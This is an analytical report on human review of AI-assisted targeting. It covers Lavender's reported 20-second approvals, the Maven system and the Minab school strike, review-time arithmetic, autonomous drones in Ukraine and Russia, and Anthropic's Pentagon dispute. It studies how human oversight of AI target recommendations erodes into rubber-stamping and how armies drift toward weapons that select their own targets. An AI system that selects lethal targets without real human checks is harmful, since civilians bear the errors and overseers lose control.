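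One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. He said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The army supposedly knew the program made errors in about 10 percent of cases. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites the *Guardian*'s figure of 37,000 potential targets.

At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight-hour days could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly identified about 3,700 people as militants. Checking that the target is male would miss almost all of those errors, because it doesn't distinguish militants from other men.

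The Israeli military disputes this account of human review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says the computer's data is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Nover reports that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. Kahn and colleagues, citing later *Washington Post* reporting, also think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the way the army used Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

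The 20-second figure is one person's account of his own practice, so it does not establish what most officers did. But the military's answer does not refute it, because a 20-second approval is still a human decision. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important judgement was the commander's decision about how much doubt to accept for thousands of people at once. An officer who then applied that standard to one name may have authorised the strike while exercising little judgement of his own.

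### Human review in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, while Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* gives an official figure of 11,000 on day 32. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons.

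*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions". No public evidence shows that Maven has attacked anything without a person's approval. The campaign therefore seems to have met a requirement for human authorisation, at least formally.

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. A Tomahawk is a cruise missile and not a drone, but the human review before launch raises the same questions. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November. Unnamed officials and others familiar with the inquiry have described these failures:

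- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a program that was not connected to the database. Others reviewed the building several more times and nobody corrected the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

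- The White House wanted an overwhelming attack, which left less time to settle the targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

- Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence. No one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

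Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) blamed people for feeding Maven outdated data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show that AI decided to attack the school.

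Even if Maven worked as designed, the staff who expected a warning may have taken the absence of one as reassurance. Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because a machine raised no alarm. The aircraft test could not measure such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

Haste is only part of the explanation, since analysts had missed the mistake for years before the war. It is still unclear what the person who approved the strike saw, or for how long. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a human had verified the target. The inquiry that might answer them is still secret. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than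 humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Review time when the targets multiply

A fixed staff has less time to check each target as the number of targets rises. If 20 reviewers can each spend 10 hours a day checking targets, they have 12,000 minutes a day in total, which must be divided among all the day's targets.

| Targets in a day (illustrative) | Time per target | Time each, if two people must check separately | Reviewers needed to spend two hours on each |
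|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 20 |
| 500 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 200 |
| 2,000 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 400 |

The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public, but 20 is a plausible size for a modern targeting staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

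Wrong strikes can increase faster than the number of targets when operators have less time to check each one. In a hypothetical case, 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong, a two-hour check catches 80 percent of those, and a 12-minute check catches 30 percent. If operators have 200 hours in total, they can spend two hours on each of 100 targets, and an average of 0.4 of the two wrong targets get through. With 1,000 targets they have 12 minutes for each, and an average of 14 of the 20 wrong targets get through. Ten times as many targets therefore produce 35 times as many wrong strikes, with no change in the software's accuracy.

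Claims by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, imply even less time. Democracy Now! quotes him as saying that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 40 hours a week, each target took an average of 2.4 minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was describing planning in general, which may not include the final approval.

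The calculation is too pessimistic if an army has checked many of its targets before the war begins. Reviewers can also spend more time on the difficult targets. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are obvious, such as radars in open desert, five minutes on each takes 75 hours. That leaves 125 hours for the other 100, or 75 minutes each. But this works only if somebody knows which targets are difficult. The database listed the Minab school as a military site, so reviewers might well have counted it among the 900 obvious targets.

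### Interfaces, training, evidence and records

Better interfaces can help, but there is little evidence from weapons systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent designs that take human limitations into account.

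Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. However, Holbrook's participants gave an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Asking for a first opinion is probably not enough when the operator cannot test either answer.

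**Training** is supported by the cadets' results, but it can also teach people to trust a machine too much, as it did with the Patriot crews. Kahn and colleagues warn that official procedures may call for staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. They also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews may therefore need practice with software that sometimes fails, even if the real system rarely does.

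Simply teaching operators to distrust machines would also be dangerous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

**Independent evidence** has the strongest support. It explains much of the difference between Holbrook's volunteers and the cadets, and it let the officer over Serbia recognise a church steeple. Such evidence already existed at Minab. The New Indian Express reports that satellite images showed walls between the school and the base, separate entrances and a playground, and Military Times reports that the school had its own website. A reviewer who looked beyond the database would have had a good chance of noticing the school.

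Palantir has since given Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. This could save lives, but staff who once relied on the absence of a warning from Maven may rely on it even more now. A separate team that starts from recent images and public sources would be a more independent check. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't study the results of its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping.

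Some psychological evidence supports requiring operators to record their reasons for a strike. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to account for their performance or accuracy. The study did not test written reasons for lethal strikes. The requirement would also achieve little if software wrote the reasons, because an operator who only signs a justification has not explained why he believes the target is military. Maven already drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times.

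The record also has to reach the next person. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 wrote them down in a program that the people choosing targets did not use. If the 20 reviewers in the calculation divided the 1,000 targets among them and wrote a one-minute note on each, this would take about 17 of their combined 200 hours. That is feasible, but reading the earlier notes on each target would also take time.

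## Do the rules survive war and political pressure?

Rules on human authorisation have survived best where they hinder an army little. In Ukraine a person still appears to choose the target in most drone attacks, partly because last-mile autonomy lets a drone finish the attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator. But Russia has probably used drones that select their own targets, and a former Ukrainian defence minister says his country has tested such a drone in real strikes. The AI company Anthropic kept its restriction on fully autonomous weapons and lost its Pentagon work. Five countries on Russia's border gave up a binding ban on landmines before anyone had attacked them.

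### How the war pushes armies towards autonomy

According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russia first turned to fibre-optic drones to get round jamming. In 2025 it turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Ukraine has put more effort into onboard AI. A drone without a control link also gives an enemy no signal to trace back to the operator.

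Both armies hunt drone crews. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. A wounded soldier may wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation. Ukraine also has too few people to replace its losses. Frontline units are at 50 to 60 percent of full strength, and some are at only 30 percent. When he became defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation.

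Only some of these pressures count against human authorisation. An army can move drone crews back if they are dying near the front, and Fedorov's near-term aim was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. A pilot in Lviv can authorise a strike just as well as one in a trench, as long as the link holds. A shortage of pilots is a good reason to automate the flying, which takes much longer than approving a target. Jamming is the hard case when it cuts the link before anyone has chosen a target, because the army must then give up either the attack or the authorisation.

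Russia has more soldiers, so a shortage of people explains less of its interest in autonomy, but jamming and the danger to pilots affect Russia too.

Ukrainian advocates of autonomy also argue that Russia will build these weapons whatever Ukraine does. Fedorov told the Washington Post that regulation should come later and that Ukraine's priority was to "get there first" (translated from Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*). A specialist interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop development") said that a human should make the final decision to strike, but doubted that Russia would respect an agreement requiring this. He compared stopping work on autonomy to the United States giving up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union continued.

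### What the figures measure

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, claimed in September 2026 that AI-guided drone strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Hindustan Times reports a tenfold increase in successful strikes, while the LB.ua interviewee describes a tenfold increase over six months in the use of drones with some autonomy. None of them gives the initial number of strikes.

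The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) lists about 105,800 verified strikes by all drones in January and 200,218 in June. If AI guided 1 percent of the January strikes, or about 1,060, a tenfold increase would bring the number to 10,600, only about 5 percent of the June total. If AI guided 5 percent in January, the same increase would bring its share to about a quarter in June. Crews earn points for each verified strike and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to report every hit.

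The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its add-on module, which locks on to a target, raises a drone's hit rate two to five times. The module costs from $150 and adds 10 to 20 percent to a drone's price. If a $1,000 drone hits once in five attempts, each hit costs $5,000. Doubling the hit rate with a $150 module would cut that to about $2,900, so the module would save money even at the low end of the company's claim. But the company has an obvious interest in the figure, and a fivefold increase is possible only if no more than one drone in five was hitting before.

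All these figures mix drones whose targets people chose with any that chose their own. The two are hard to tell apart, as the defence ministry's trials in September show. Each drone flew two kilometres, then had to detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven companies' systems passed, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated summary. A drone that can do this could attack either a vehicle its pilot has picked out or the first suitable vehicle it detects.

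According to Hindustan Times, the ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That falls short of human authorisation to fire, since the decision could simply be to switch on an autonomous hunting mode.

The Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of over 200 kilometres, raises the same doubt on a larger scale. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*) that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 of them at targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. The Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. That could mean last-mile autonomy or greater autonomy, and the number of launches does not show how often a person chose the target.

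Predictions of pilotless warfare have tended to be premature. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, Robert Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in September 2024 that the country's drones would stop needing human pilots within six to eight months. The drones still need pilots. Danylo Tsvok, a Ukrainian official who works on military AI, told AP that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy".

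### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker quoted above, of a Ukrainian test two years earlier. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up.

In his account, a team launched ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. The drones then switched to a mode in which their own software searched a defined area and attacked what it found. From then on, nobody had any connection to them, not even a video feed. Two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the attack a one-off test. The journal's later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places it near Chasiv Yar, a town just west of Bakhmut, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed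 it.

The story is technically plausible, since small computers could already recognise people and vehicles in 2024. But the only source is one man, who sells autonomous drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules, so a successful test helps his case. Without a video feed, he could not have watched the drones select their victims, so his report of two deaths must rest on some other observation, perhaps by a surveillance drone. On the other hand, he gained little by admitting to something his own government says it does not do.

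Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, but it does not identify the rule. A general ban would conflict with the use of the Octopus interceptor, which needs no approval for each interception. The prohibition may cover only attacks on people and ground targets, or may be a policy that officials apply case by case. If it was already in force in mid-2024, the test either violated it or was exempt.

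Fedorov, a better-placed witness, has since described something similar. He was defence minister for six months until President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. He said that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio link to a pilot. He also said the drones had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the weapon was not in mass production.

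His account is stronger than Kokhanovskyy's because he ran the ministry at the time and had no need to mention the tests. But it isn't disinterested, because he told Kramer that he might work on this weapon, among other technologies, in the private sector. He is now setting up a defence company whose investors include Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Știrile ProTV's *Demis de Zelenski, fostul ministru ucrainean al Apărării*.

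If Fedorov is right, Ukraine's official position was already inaccurate while he was minister, unless "field" means only routine use, not combat trials. Soldiers and officials could sincerely interpret the word that way. That interpretation would also let a government carry out autonomous strikes for years without changing its stated policy.

### The drones with no antennas

There is more physical evidence for the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, described earlier. About six small Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, and none transmitted radio signals. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men died.

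Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drones selected their own targets. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) set out their reasons:

- The wreckage had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.

- The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the view from its camera to stay on course.

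- Code on the computer showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

The code is the best evidence. The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering, since a drone can also fly a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian version of the New York Times report, acknowledges this but says such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. That is slightly overstated, because navigating by comparing camera images with stored terrain also takes computing power. The code's list of objects to attack is much harder to explain as navigation software.

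The Times photographed the Nvidia computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claim that this drone also carried an Nvidia computer therefore depends on Ukrainian officials and on its similarity to the others. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, though local authorities are also taking precautions against image recognition. They have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

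TechRadar wrote that the drone locked on only after a human operator had picked the target, which would make this ordinary last-mile autonomy. But the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have picked out a tank by video during the flight, and TechRadar's account can be right only if the station itself counts as the target. In either case, it is wrong to call the deaths a machine's choice, because the drone crashed on its way to something else, and a pre-programmed drone could have crashed into the same wall.

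The strike did not clearly break any known Russian rule. Russia has argued at the UN that limits on targets and area can amount to control, and an operator sending a drone to one petrol station to attack one kind of object might meet that standard. The more obvious legal problem is that Russia appears to have tested a weapon on a civilian petrol station. That would be unlawful even if a person had piloted the drone, unless the station was a military objective.

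The UN report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya is weaker evidence than it often appears. It says the operators had programmed the weapons to strike without requiring a data connection, but the weapons may still have had one. The report also does not identify anyone a Kargu-2 killed in this way.

| Case | Evidence that software chose the target | How good it is | Stated policy of the side that launched it |
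|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | A few lines in a UN experts' report | Weak, and the manufacturer disputes it | No known rule |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | The drone developer's account | Plausible but unconfirmed | Ukraine says it does not field such weapons |
| Crimea, 2026 | A former defence minister's account | Fairly good, without physical evidence | The same |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Wreckage, code and similar drones | Good for self-guidance, fairly good for target selection | No known rule against it |

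In an earlier GZERO Media interview, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, said that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". By August 2026 she was describing the Zaporizhzhia strike as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians.

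### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Rules can come under political pressure away from the battlefield, as Anthropic's did in early 2026. The company, which makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Officials then asked Anthropic to drop both exclusions. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is essential and the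 second that it is dangerous.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. This argument has some merit, because voters can hold an elected government, but not a software company, accountable for a war, and a supplier that can forbid a use might do so in the middle of a campaign. But suppliers are normally free to decide what they sell, and a department that really did not want these weapons would have given up little by agreeing not to use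 the company's AI in them.

The Pentagon's directive does not prohibit such weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. Anthropic's contract was therefore stricter than the directive.

After the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mainly used against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the contract stopped its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can weaken that limit by rewriting its policy.

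Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. The courts reached different provisional results:

1. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in the federal district court in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids.

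2. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, and thought the government had the stronger claim to protection while the case continued. They put the case on a fast schedule.

Neither ruling decided whether the military should be able to use AI in autonomous weapons. As of April 2026, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies while both cases continued.

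The company kept its rule under serious pressure, although doing so harmed it considerably. But a supplier's refusal restrains an army only if other suppliers refuse too. Such a refusal also does little to restrict the small recognition programs in Ukraine's drones, which run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars and do not need a large language model.

### A binding ban under threat

A treaty might protect the requirement for human authorisation better than a policy or contract would. The landmine ban is the closest recent test. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. These mines explode when someone steps on or near them, without anyone authorising the explosion.

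In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, because of the military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. All five parliaments approved the withdrawals. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

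None of the five countries was at war, but the threat of an attack was enough to end a legal commitment to give up anti-personnel mines, which Finland and Poland had made only in 2012. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines to comply.

Ukraine could not leave as easily, because a state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends stays bound by the convention until the conflict is over. The drafters had foreseen that governments would want to leave just when the ban mattered. President Zelensky nevertheless signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, and Ukraine then told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation, which the convention does not provide for. The United States had already agreed in November 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines that the convention forbade Ukraine to accept.

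This history suggests that states near a dangerous neighbour will abandon a weapons ban if they think it makes them more likely to lose a war. But a requirement for human authorisation differs from those bans in several ways, some of which could make it more likely to survive a war and others less likely.

The convention bans anti-personnel mines outright, whereas a rule of human authorisation would let armies keep their drones. A Polish general who gives up mines needs another way to slow infantry. If he only has to approve each target, he loses just the attacks in which jamming cuts the link before he can do so, and last-mile autonomy makes those less frequent. The pressure to leave an authorisation treaty might therefore be weaker than the pressure to leave the convention.

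A treaty requiring human authorisation would be much easier to break than the landmine treaty was to leave. The five states that left had to debate, vote and notify the UN, so everyone knew months in advance. Finland also needed new mines because it had destroyed its stocks. A government could remove the need for human authorisation with a software update and remain in the treaty that requires it. States would then have less reason to leave openly, and outsiders might take their continued membership as a sign that the rule was working.

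The landmine ban also had years to build a stigma against mines before any state left. About 160 states remain members, most of them far from Russia. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would begin during a war in which both armies are testing such weapons.

### Looking for rules that held

Three things can happen to a rule under pressure. A state may change it openly, as the five states did with landmines. It may keep the wording but drift from it in practice, as seems to have happened in Ukraine if Fedorov's account of Crimea is accurate. The Israeli officer who said he approved targets in 20 seconds would be another example, although a human still gave approval in that case. Or people may keep following the rule even when breaking it would help them.

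Evidence that people followed the rule under pressure is harder to find, partly because a drone that waits for permission isn't newsworthy. Such evidence requires a real rule, a real temptation to break it and some sign that people complied anyway, and each of the best candidates lacks at least one of these.

Ordinary attack drones in Ukraine are the largest group. Meduza reports that, until the Zaporizhzhia tests, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. This suggests that human authorisation lasted through years of jamming and a huge number of attacks. It may have lasted because software could not yet reliably find its own targets. If so, neither side had much reason to drop the requirement, but the incentive to drop it grows as the software improves.

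In **Operation Spiderweb**, a more impressive case, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters in June 2025. Their software could identify and rank targets and continue an attack after losing the radio link, but Just Security reports that operators still selected the targets by hand. The raid was among Ukraine's most important of the war, and a commander afraid of jamming might have left everything to the software. But the operators reportedly had a working connection through Russian mobile phone networks, so they could keep human authorisation without jeopardising the raid.

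According to Small Wars Journal, Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires a human only at the last step. He dislikes this restriction and says he has already tested drones without it. If he included the human because Ukraine's rules demand it, those rules are influencing the design of at least one weapon during a war. A mass attack that overwhelms the operators would test whether the rules hold.

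Norway is the clearest case of a state keeping such a rule under pressure, although the rule concerns landmines. Like Finland, it borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the landmine treaty when Finland left. The Norwegian government argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300, so keeping the ban was a smaller sacrifice for Norway. Even so, bordering Russia did not lead every government to the same decision.

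Anthropic is the best-documented case of an organisation accepting harm to itself to keep a limit, but it is a company and the limit was on its own product. There is no comparable public case of an army losing battles or equipment because it insisted on human authorisation. Evidence of one could come from records of attacks that crews abandoned because jamming cut the link before anyone had approved the target. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is known to have published such records.
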